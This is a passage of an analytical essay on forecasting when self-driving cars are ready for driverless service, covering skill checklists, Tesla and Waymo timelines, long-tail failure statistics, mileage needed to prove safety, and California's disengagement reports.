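### Tesla's "feature complete" target

In February 2019, Elon Musk said on a podcast by ARK Invest, a Tesla shareholder, that Tesla's self-driving software would be "feature complete" that year. He explained that the car would find its owner in a parking lot, pick them up and drive them to their destination without an intervention. Fortune (2019) took this to mean that a Tesla could drive with nobody in it.

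Musk had been more careful than that. In the next part of his answer, quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Features Coming by End of 2019 Says Elon Musk*, he warned that people wrongly "extrapolate" from the phrase to a car that "requires no observation". Electrek's *Tesla’s Self-Driving system is coming by the end of the year* (2019) also reported that the driver would still have to oversee the car. Musk was right to distinguish between a car that has all the features and one that people can trust to use them without supervision. But two months later he promised a million robotaxis for 2020, as though a car with all the features would earn that trust within a year.

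Tesla missed the 2019 target. In October 2020 it gave a small group of customers a test version that could steer through city streets and junctions, which had been the largest missing feature. That is probably the fairest date for calling the list largely satisfied, though the cars often needed their drivers' help and so fell short of Musk's "without intervention". In January 2025 Musk was planning to launch unsupervised driving in Austin by that June, Fortune (2025) reported. Tesla gave its first taxi rides with no monitor aboard in January 2026, seven months later than he had planned and more than five years after the test version.

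| List | Largely satisfied | Driverless service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's 28 requirements | 3 November 2007, by six cars in a race | Waymo, 8 October 2020 | 12 years 11 months |
| NHTSA's 28 competencies and Waymo's 47 | October 2017, by Waymo's own account | Waymo, 8 October 2020 | 3 years |
| Tesla's "feature complete" | October 2020, for selected customers | Tesla, 22 January 2026, with staff following | 5 years 3 months |

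The gaps range from three years to nearly thirteen, so nobody could have worked out when a service would open just from knowing that the car had satisfied its list. We suspect that Waymo's gap was the shortest because it had run thousands of variations before it was satisfied, whereas DARPA's finishers had about a week of qualifying and one day of racing. Waymo was also further along than anyone else when it wrote its additions, which could also explain the shorter gap, and three cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

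### Why the ticks come years early

A tick records that the car passed a test, but not how often it fails. Suppose a car botches one left turn in a thousand. It would still complete 50 staged turns without a mistake about 95 percent of the time, and the testers would reasonably tick the box. A taxi fleet with the same failure rate, making thousands of left turns a day, would botch several of them. In May 2021, a Waymo taxi mishandled traffic cones and stopped, even though temporary traffic control devices were on both the 2016 and 2017 lists and Waymo had foreseen the problem and practised for it.

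The skills also interact. In dry weather and light traffic, a car making an unprotected left turn waits for a gap and goes. The turn is harder if it is raining, a cyclist is approaching behind a van, and a delivery truck is blocking the lane the car is turning into. Rain makes the cyclist harder to detect and lengthens the braking distance, so the car needs a larger gap. A car normally stops and waits when its lane is blocked, but stopping halfway through a left turn would leave it in the path of oncoming traffic. A car could pass separate checks for left turns, cyclists, wet roads and blocked lanes and still lack a good plan for this junction.

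Cruise's accident in October 2023 was partly a failure of this sort. The fourth item on NHTSA's list is moving out of the travel lane and parking. After the collision, Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, although pulling over is often the safe thing to do.

There are too many combinations to list each one separately. Waymo's 47 items form 1,081 pairs and 16,215 groups of three. Many of those could never occur or would be harmless, and Waymo's simulator covered some of the others by adding joggers and motorcycles to a junction or changing the speed of oncoming cars. But somebody still has to choose which combinations to test.

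Finally, a list can't include what its authors didn't think of. DARPA may have left out pedestrians on purpose, since it was racing experimental robots, but NHTSA seems less likely to have omitted school buses and railway crossings deliberately. The problem is partly that NHTSA defined a behavioural competency as the ability to operate in conditions that the car "will regularly encounter", which leaves most rare conditions to some other kind of test.

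Waymo tried to go further by having staff jump out of canvas bags and portable toilets at the roadside and throw stacks of paper in front of the sensors. Its list also included an item for "unanticipated" weather and lighting, but testers can only stage conditions they have anticipated. Ron Medford, then Waymo's safety director, conceded in the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo is the first company to give a detailed self-driving safety report* (2017) that "you can't expect to program the car for everything you're possibly going to see". He said that extensive practice helps, and that a car that doesn't know what to do can pull over.

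### What the lists are good for

Most of these lists were not meant as forecasts. The PATH researchers called their competencies "necessary, but by no means sufficient", a phrase that NHTSA put in an endnote. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommended competency tests as a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further assessment (AVSC, 2021). Waymo also called its scenario tests a starting point.

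Lists of driving skills work well as minimum requirements, because lacking a listed skill is much stronger evidence about a car's readiness than having one. A car that can't handle roundabouts isn't ready for a town that has them, however well it does everything else. In 2012, Google's cars had trouble with construction zones, and that alone showed they weren't ready for unrestricted city service.

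Lists also help engineers notice missing functions. NHTSA asked manufacturers to consider all known competencies and to document why they considered any inapplicable. A company that had worked only from DARPA's list would have had to explain why it had not covered pedestrians. Engineers can also rerun a fixed set of scenarios after every software update to see whether a change that improved merging has made left turns worse.

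Researchers and companies now combine the lists with other evidence. One research team paired its 14-item test with a separate "driving intelligence test", which found several safety-critical cases. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) reports that by June 2025 Waymo was using twelve criteria to decide whether it was ready to deploy, because it believed that no single measure was enough.

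California has moved the same way. According to Inside Global Tech, the rules the state finalised in April 2026 require a "safety case", a documented argument with evidence on at least 14 subjects. Companies must also test with a driver, then without one, before they deploy. For ordinary cars, these tests must total at least 100,000 miles. That is a short distance if the aim is to find rare failures, as Waymo's cars in California together drove that far about every seven hours last summer.

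### Waymo's "false summit"

A good driver-assistance system can satisfy almost any list of features and still need a driver. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called improving such a system for full autonomy "a false summit". It argued that a company needs a system built for the purpose, and that such a system matures only by driving with no human in the car. Waymo had already made the second point in December 2025, in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*.

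Its reasoning was that human supervisors may "unconsciously smooth over" unfamiliar situations. If a driver takes the wheel when a van blocks the lane, for example, engineers can only estimate whether the car would have found a way round or sat there for an hour. Other problems arise only when the driver's seat is empty, as when a police officer walks up to the window to give an instruction.

The post didn't name Tesla, but Electrek read it as a rebuke of Tesla's strategy and compared the two services in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. Tesla had confirmed in July that it had driven 380,000 miles without supervision in its first year, roughly what Waymo drives in a day. Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

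We think these figures only partly support Waymo's argument. Tesla was running taxis without monitors in six cities by September 2026, which disproves the "false summit" claim if it means that a company can't get from driver assistance to any driverless service. But Tesla's record fits the claim well if it means that the hardest part of the work begins after the features are in place. Tesla could still expand quickly, though 380,000 miles is too few to show how its software handles rarer dangers.

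Waymo's own history is also less clear-cut than its post suggests. In 2012 it developed a system that drove on freeways but relied on a person to take over, and it abandoned that system because testers trusted it too much and stopped watching the road. That is a good reason not to sell such a system, but it doesn't show that the software could never have improved enough to drive alone. Waymo also relied on human supervision for years. Just before the Phoenix opening, Waymo (2020) reported more than 20 million miles of automated driving on public roads, most of them presumably supervised by trained drivers.

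Waymo competes with Tesla, and its argument serves its own interests. Axios pointed out in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with a long head start. Axios also thought that rapid advances in AI might still provide a faster route to self-driving.

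## Why rare failures decide the date

Basic probability shows how a car can pass every test on a checklist and seem nearly perfect on every trip, yet fail a thousand times more often than a company could accept in a car it sends out with no one inside.

### Many steps in a row

A taxi ride is a chain of steps, such as pulling out, changing lanes and turning left. Suppose a ride has twenty steps, the car completes each one with a probability of 99%, and an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another. The probability of completing the whole ride is then 0.99^20, or about 82%. A car that scored 99 out of 100 on every item in a checklist would therefore fail on nearly one ride in five. To complete 99% of its rides, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

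A 1% failure rate would be far too high for Waymo, which would have over 5,000 failures a week in its 500,000 or more rides. At one failure per million rides, it would have about one every two weeks.

Real failures are often correlated. If a single fault, such as a dirty sensor, causes all the errors made by the car in the example, they cluster on a few rides, and the car could complete as many as 99% of its rides. If no two errors fall on the same ride, it completes only 80%.

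Correlated failures are more dangerous across a fleet, because all the cars run the same software. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists clock changes, blizzards and Halloween costumes among the events that could confuse many cars on the same day. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars and held up traffic across the city, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. Multiplying one car's failure rate on an ordinary day by the size of the fleet could not have predicted that.

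Recovering from errors can make a car much more reliable. If the car detects and corrects nine out of ten of its errors before they cause a failure, its failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 98% of the twenty-step rides. A driverless car can recover by stopping safely or by asking remote staff for help.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, considers that help essential, but his *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* also describes how it can go wrong. The car may not detect that it needs help, and the assistant may misread the scene, lack the time or the controls to fix the problem, or make a mistake. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) gives an example from Austin in January 2026, when a robotaxi's remote assistant had to judge whether a vehicle was a school bus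 with active signals. The robotaxi then drove past the bus, which had stopped with its red lights on. Three human drivers had also passed it.

### A constant rate of failure

For longer distances, it is easier to count miles than steps. Let M be the average distance between failures, and assume the car is equally likely to fail in every mile. Its chance of driving t miles without failing is then exp(−t/M). If M is 10,000 miles, the car has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 miles and a 37% chance of completing 10,000.

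The formula also gives how far the car can go with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, the distance is M ln 2, or about 0.69M, which is 6,900 miles for this car. For a 99% chance, it is only about 0.01M, or 100 miles. The 50% distance is about 69 times the 99% distance whatever M is, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the distance by about ten.

Demonstrations are misleading because they are often too short to reveal rare failures. A car that needed a takeover every 3,000 miles on average would still complete a crossing like Alex Roy's without one 37% of the time, but it would need takeovers far too often to work as a taxi with nobody watching.

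*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same formula to AI agents, replacing miles with the time a person would need for the task. Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

A constant failure rate is a simplification, and it may be wrong for agents. It implies that tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the success rate held up until tasks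 reached a certain length, then fell sharply. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

But Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves behind that conclusion can't establish it. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve, because the successes among the longest tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Zhao also ran four experiments on two models and found that the models did worse on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps in total. That undermines the idea of calculating a long task's reliability from that of its parts.

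A car's overall failure rate also depends on where it drives. Suppose a car fails once every 100,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles downtown. If it splits its miles evenly between the two, it fails about once every 2,000 miles. If the company then shifts it to 90% freeway miles, it fails about once every 9,200. The published figure would improve more than fourfold without any change to the software.

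### The long tail

Failures have different causes, although we have treated them all alike so far. Engineers usually fix the most common causes first, which leaves a long tail of many rare ones. How long those take to fix depends on what share of all failures they produce.

Suppose, for illustration, that the k-th most common kind of failure occurs in proportion to 1/k², so the second kind is a quarter as common as the first and the tenth is a hundredth as common. The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the first kind causes about 61% of all failures. Once engineers have fixed the K most common kinds, the remaining terms add up to about 1/K, which is about 0.61/K of the original total. They must therefore fix about 6 kinds to remove 90% of failures, 60 to remove 99%, and 600 to remove 99.9%.

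If the company needs to remove 99.9% before it can take out the driver, its engineers have done 1% of the fixes when they have removed 90% of the failures. An executive could honestly announce at that point that the work was "90 percent done". The result depends heavily on the shape of the tail, as a thinner and a fatter one show:

| How common the k-th kind is | Fixes to remove 90% | Fixes to remove 99% | Fixes to remove 99.9% | Share of fixes done at "90%" |
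|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/k³ | 2 | 6 | 20 | 10% |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 6 | 60 | 600 | 1% |
| Proportional to 1/k^1.5 | 59 | 5,900 | 590,000 | 0.01% |

The later kinds of failure are also much harder to find. If the car in the 1/k² example starts out failing every 1,000 miles, the sixth kind turns up about once every 59,000 miles, the sixtieth once every 5.9 million, and the six-hundredth once every 590 million. Even Waymo's California fleet, at last summer's pace, would encounter the six-hundredth kind only about once every four and a half years. In this example, each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before, and engineers need about a hundred times as many miles to find what to fix.

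Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail of surprises could prevent a company from reaching acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Later that year, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once every 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. After the same billion miles, engineers have seen only 1% of them. If they fix all the kinds they have seen, the average gap between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

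The two cars would have had the same failure rate at the start, so nobody could have told from that rate alone which one was about to become safe.

Koopman's second car could never become safe through road testing, yet driverless taxis now serve the public in many cities. The tail of rare cases on real roads presumably falls somewhere between his two examples. Companies have also reduced the number of rare cases by limiting where the cars drive, and have made many others harmless by having the car stop and ask for help. Koopman sees this reliance on remote staff as the industry's admission that training alone can't solve the problem. In 2026 he thought that catching enough of the rare cases was "easily a decade away", if anyone could do it at all. His estimate seems right for cars that drive anywhere without help, but a service limited to one city seems able to open without catching as many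 rare cases.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, described the problem more optimistically in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo in about 2014 had made him think the technology was very close. He called the remaining work a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes as much effort as reaching 90% did, and each further nine takes the same effort again. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

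At that pace, each nine takes roughly two years, so the total time depends on how many nines a car needs. That number depends heavily on whether failures are counted per mile or per trip, which Karpathy didn't specify. A car that works on 90% of trips has one nine, while human drivers in the United States drive almost 99.999999% of miles without a death, which is almost eight nines.

Equal work for every nine doesn't fit the 1/k² example, in which each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last. The two can be reconciled if one fix often removes many kinds of failure. For example, a system that has learned to avoid unfamiliar objects can cope with both a fallen mattress and a fallen ladder, while a rule written for the mattress may be useless for the ladder. Suppose each fix also removes a tenth of the other remaining kinds, chosen at random. On average, the remaining failures then shrink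 by at least a tenth each time, so no nine, early or late, takes more than about 22 fixes. Removing 99.9% of failures would take at most about 66 fixes instead of 600.

How much learning spreads in this way is probably the main uncertainty in the long-tail argument. Waymo took less time to open its later cities to everyone, which suggests that it didn't have to start again in each place. But Koopman points out that training on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it, and cites press reports of a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Koopman, Kane and Black observed that a company relying on road testing alone would have to reset its mileage to zero after every fix to rule this out.

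Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, give a mathematical reason to be pessimistic about collecting more data. Human drivers often have several acceptable choices, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right, but recordings show only the one the driver made. When a network learns by imitation, these arbitrary choices in common cases add noise that drowns out what it could learn from a rare case. In their simplified model with a 1/k² tail, the data needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the error, so cutting errors tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. They proved this only for a small artificial network, and they work for Mobileye, which sells its own approach to self-driving. They also think better-chosen data could overcome the problem.

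### Proof by driving

A company may have fixed enough rare failures without being able to prove it. If a car's true failure rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn reaches −ln 0.05, or about 3. So after n miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. At that confidence level, Roy's 3,000 miles rule out a car that needs a takeover more than once every 1,000 miles, but not one that needs a takeover every 2,000 miles, which would complete the trip without one 22% of the time.

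In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Koopman, Kane and Black used the slightly higher death rate of 2016 and got a minimum of 255 million miles. The required distance rises to 403 million miles if there is one death and 535 million if there are two. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for their fleet of 100 cars.

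Derek Jones (2025) called the 400-year calculation "just silly" in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a system safety mailing list. He asked why anyone would test only 100 cars when 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than six months. He is right that a larger fleet would shorten the test, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles, and a company can hardly put 100,000 driverless cars on the road before it knows whether they are safe enough to be there. By the end of 2025, five years after it opened in Phoenix, Waymo had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles.

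Waymo therefore couldn't have shown by driving alone that its cars killed fewer people per mile than human drivers before it let the public ride in them. Even if its roughly 20 million automated miles up to then had involved no deaths, they could only have shown that the death rate was below one per 6.7 million miles, which is about 14 times the human rate. Injuries are common enough to test much sooner. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower injury rate.

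RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that allowing driverless cars on the road early, rather than waiting for proof, might help them improve faster and save more lives overall. It also noted that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Cruise's history shows that this danger was real for at least one company.

Other evidence can reduce the miles needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Xingyu Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a Bayesian method, which starts from how confident an assessor is before the road test. If the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it takes 476 million. The assessor would need a reason to be 90% sure, such as a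 simple backup system that doesn't rely on machine learning and that engineers can check thoroughly.

These figures hold only if the car stays the same, but companies update their software constantly. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving an update requires. If the old version has completed its 69 million miles and the engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

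### Extrapolating from past failures

Engineers would rather forecast when a system will be ready than wait for proof. Software reliability growth models are formulas that describe how failures become less frequent as engineers find and fix faults. An analyst fits one to the times of past failures and uses it to predict when the next ones will occur. If the gaps between failures have grown, the model projects how much longer they will become.

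Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They improved the forecasts by correcting for the models' earlier errors, and found them valuable for planning future tests. But they argued strongly against using the same trend to decide whether a car is safe.

Part of their objection is that disengagements are an unreliable measure of danger. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed because luck prevented a crash. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch less closely, so they could miss a growing share of the dangers that remain. Disengagements would then fall faster than the danger does. A company that knows the public is judging it by disengagements also has a reason to reduce those instead of the risk.

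Their other objection would apply even to perfect data. A downward trend over many updates doesn't mean that every update was an improvement, and the public will ride in cars running the latest one. If that update made the car much worse, the model would keep predicting progress until the next failure came unexpectedly early.

Early in testing, most failures come from a few common kinds, so fixing them makes the failure rate drop quickly. In the 1/k² example, the first six fixes remove about 90% of the original failures, and the next six remove less than 5%. Anyone who extrapolated from the early pace would expect the car to be ready much sooner than it will be.

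### What a measure needs in order to follow the tail

A measure of rare failures has to give their rate per mile driven, which neither a list of skills nor a running total of miles does. It should count only failures that would have caused harm if a person hadn't taken over, because takeovers for a rough ride or a wrong turn are far more common and may become rarer for different reasons. It should also separate freeways from city streets and one software version from the next, because a change in the mix of roads or software can look like progress.

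To show that a car fails less than once in a million miles, testers also need to drive it at least 3 million miles without a failure, or several times more if some failures occur. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that ordinary random testing may consist almost entirely of safe situations. Testers can learn more from the same effort by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for how rare they are. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) did this for a highway scenario and estimated the accident probability 2 to 20 times faster than with random simulation. However, a simulator can only make an event more frequent if somebody has built it in, so testers still need to find out which rare events matter, as Koopman, Kane and Black point out.

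Knowing whether the failures are new would help most. Koopman's two cars have the same failure rate at first, but after a billion miles almost every surprise the first one meets is a repeat, while about 99% of the second one's have happened only once. The share of failures whose kind has appeared exactly once is a standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Engineers have to decide which failures count as the same kind, and that decision is partly subjective, but a company that published this share every year would reveal much more about its remaining work than one that announced it was 99% finished. Of the measures companies published before driverless service began, counts of takeovers per mile came closest to what is needed, because they at least related failures to the distance driven.

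## California's disengagement reports

California has the longest public record of takeovers per mile. Since 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing self-driving cars, has required permit holders to report each year how far their cars drove in automated mode and how often they disengaged. Journalists and analysts used these figures to calculate miles per disengagement, which for a decade was the closest thing the industry had to a ranking of companies.

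### What counted and who decided

California counted a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safety required the driver to take over immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. Taking the wheel to park at the end of a shift didn't count. Waymo uses the word more broadly than California, for any exit from automated mode, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

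For each disengagement, companies gave the car, the date, the place and a description of the cause. They also gave each car's monthly mileage, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). A reporting year runs from December to November, except for the first, which began in September 2014. Seven companies filed for that first period. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave their drivers' exact reaction times, while others wrote only that their drivers reacted in less than a second. Tesla reported having no disengagements and supplied nothing else, according to *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of those first filings.

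The companies decided for themselves which events met the definition. Test drivers are told to take over if they have any safety concern, and they often do so when nothing is really wrong, according to the blog post *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. A company can replay the event in a simulator to see what the car would have done. When the simulation showed that the car would have coped, some companies still reported the event and others left it out, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). Two companies with equally good cars could therefore publish very different disengagement rates.

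Officials didn't describe the rule consistently either. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new regulations describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones. This definition is much broader than the one in the Assembly's paper, so it isn't surprising that companies read the rule differently.

The written descriptions gave less information than the form was designed to collect. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 entries for 2023, because each company reused its own templates. Outsiders therefore couldn't estimate how many failures were of a new kind, which would have been the best clue to how much work remained.

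The reports also left out many miles. Companies did not have to report driving in other states, on private roads or in simulators, or any testing of systems below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The rule exempted all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service.

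These exclusions removed much of the data a forecaster would have wanted. Waymo drove nearly 2 million automated miles in 2017, but only 352,545 of them in California, because it was concentrating on Phoenix, where it would launch. The reports left out driving by Tesla's customers because their cars are at Level 2. Later, the deployment exemption also excluded most of Waymo's driving within California. By the Assembly's count, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between the start of 2023 and September 2025, but its disengagement rate for the 2025 reporting year is based on 3.3 million miles of testing with a driver.

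### Waymo's record from 2016 to 2025

Waymo's average miles per disengagement rose every year from 2016 to 2020, when it reached almost 30,000 (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). In 2021 it fell by almost three quarters. Waymo had moved much more of its testing into San Francisco, and IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022) attributed the drop to the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* reports that the average improved from 2024 to 2025, when it was 19,234 miles. That was still a third lower than in 2020.

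| Reporting year | Test miles with a driver | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 | The Robot Report |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | The Robot Report |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | About 110 | 11,017 | Waymo |
| 2019 | Over 1.4 million | About 110 | 13,219 | Crowe |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | Crowe |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | About 290 | About 8,000 | IDTechEx |
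| 2022 | Over 2 million | About 170 | About 17,000 | State data |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 | The Robot Report |
| 2024 | Under 4 million | | Below 19,234 | Consumer Watchdog |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | Consumer Watchdog |

Between 2020 and 2025, Waymo expanded from one driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs to commercial services in several cities. Its disengagement figure worsened over the same period, so the figure does not measure progress toward full autonomy.

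Cruise's figures look better. Its cars went from more than 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to fewer than three in September 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. They averaged 1,214 miles between disengagements in 2017. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a study of how many remote operators a fleet would need, calculates an average of 5,205 miles for 2018. The average reached 12,221 miles in 2019, 28,520 in 2020, 41,700 in 2021 and about 96,000 in 2022. Cruise reported no disengagements in 2023.

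### Did the best figures belong to the companies that deployed?

For the first test, we can compare the order of six companies in the 2019 data with the order in which they opened driverless services to the public.

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2019 | Public driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 18,050 | Permits for paid service in Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 |
| Waymo | 13,219 | Phoenix suburbs, October 2020 |
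| Cruise | 12,221 | San Francisco, February 2022 |
| Nuro | 2,022 | None for passengers by early 2026 |
| Zoox | 1,596 | Las Vegas, September 2025 |
| Apple | 118 | None |

The six companies form 15 pairs, and in 11 of them the company with the better figure launched first. In three pairs it did not. Baidu had a better figure than Waymo and Cruise but launched after both, and Nuro had a better figure than Zoox but had not launched. The remaining pair, Nuro and Apple, can't be scored because neither had launched. The result is respectable given that the state told people not to use the measure to compare companies.

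The measure did well mainly because the gaps were enormous. Waymo's cars went 112 times as far between disengagements as Apple's, and no plausible difference in routes or reporting habits would account for that. Apple's cars had averaged about one mile between disengagements the year before. They still averaged only about 142 in 2023, and Apple gave up the project in 2024. Smaller gaps meant little. Baidu ranked first with just six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, so its true average could easily have been anywhere from 8,000 to 49,000 miles. Two years later, AutoX reported 50,100 miles per disengagement and DiDi about 41,000, each based on a single disengagement. IDTechEx observed that one more would have halved AutoX's result.

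In 2025, the ranking by miles per disengagement did not match how far each company had deployed. Zoox reported 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro 646. Nuro ranked last, as expected, since it had no public passenger service. But Zoox's figure was more than three times Waymo's, even though Zoox was then running only a free pilot and Waymo had a commercial business. Zoox had 20 disengagements and Waymo had 174, so the difference is too large to be chance.

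The reports don't show how much of the gap came from better driving by Zoox. Waymo had plausibly moved the driving it had practiced most to its commercial service, which the reports don't cover. Its remaining tests would have included new areas and new software, where its drivers had more reason to intervene. Zoox may also have counted disengagements differently or tested on easier routes. Zoox's own trend didn't predict its launch either. It reported 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023, based on only four disengagements, and a third of that in the year it began carrying the public.

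The most worrying case is Cruise, which reported no disengagements over 583,624 miles of testing with safety drivers in the same reporting year that one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian and it lost its permits. By the 3/n rule, a run that long without an event would normally show that the true rate was below one per 195,000 miles. The Robot Report warned that Cruise's zero didn't necessarily mean its system had no disengagements. Even if the count was accurate, it covered only interventions by test drivers, and the car in the crash had nobody inside to take over.

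### Would the trend have predicted the launch date?

Suppose a forecaster in early 2019 had Waymo's figures for 2016 to 2018 and wanted to know when driverless service would begin. The average distance between disengagements grew from 5,128 to 11,017 miles in two years, a rate that doubles it every 1.8 years. A natural target for the forecast is the average distance between crashes for human drivers, which is 246,000 miles by one later estimate.

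Reaching that target from 11,017 miles requires a 22-fold improvement, or about 4.5 doublings. At 1.8 years per doubling, that would take 8.1 years from the end of November 2018, giving a forecast date of January 2027. Waymo opened its public service in October 2020, more than six years earlier.

Unlike the executives' promises, this forecast was far too cautious. Its trend was roughly right at first, implying about 23,700 miles per disengagement for 2020, when Waymo reported 29,945. But the forecaster wrongly assumed that Waymo would wait until disengagements were as rare as human crashes. Waymo opened its service when its California cars were disengaging about eight times as often as human drivers crash.

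But many takeovers are only precautions, so a disengagement can't be counted as a crash. If fewer than one in eight of Waymo's disengagements in 2020 would otherwise have ended in a crash, its cars had already passed the 246,000-mile target when the service opened. An earlier study that Ward described counted only one accident for every 178 disengagements in the reports up to January 2017. That ratio shows how different the two events are, but it can't be used to estimate how many disengagements would have ended in a crash, because the drivers took over to prevent accidents.

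Waymo simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not intervened. The 2020 Waymo safety paper reports these simulated collisions alongside the real ones, over 6.1 million miles in the area where Waymo planned to run without drivers. These counts are much closer to what a forecaster needs than the state's disengagement figure, but they depend on Waymo's own simulator and on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

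The target is also a choice. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* gives one collision per 200,000 miles for an average American driver, and one injury per 1.25 million. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) cites 2.1 crashes reported to the police per million miles, or one every 476,000 miles. The same trend reaches these targets at very different times:

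| Human event that disengagements must match | Miles per event | Date on the 2016–2018 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, lower estimate | 200,000 | Mid-2026 |
| Crash, the estimate used above | 246,000 | January 2027 |
| Crash reported to the police | 476,000 | Late 2028 |
| Injury | 1.25 million | Spring 2031 |
| Death | 92 million | Mid-2042 |

The choice of years matters even more. The distance doubled between 2017 and 2018, so a forecaster who used only those years would have predicted 2023 for the 246,000-mile target. One who used only 2016 and 2017 would have predicted 2061. Waiting for more data wouldn't necessarily have helped. A line from the 2016 figure to the 2025 figure reaches the target in 2043, but by 2025 Waymo had already been carrying the public without drivers for five years.

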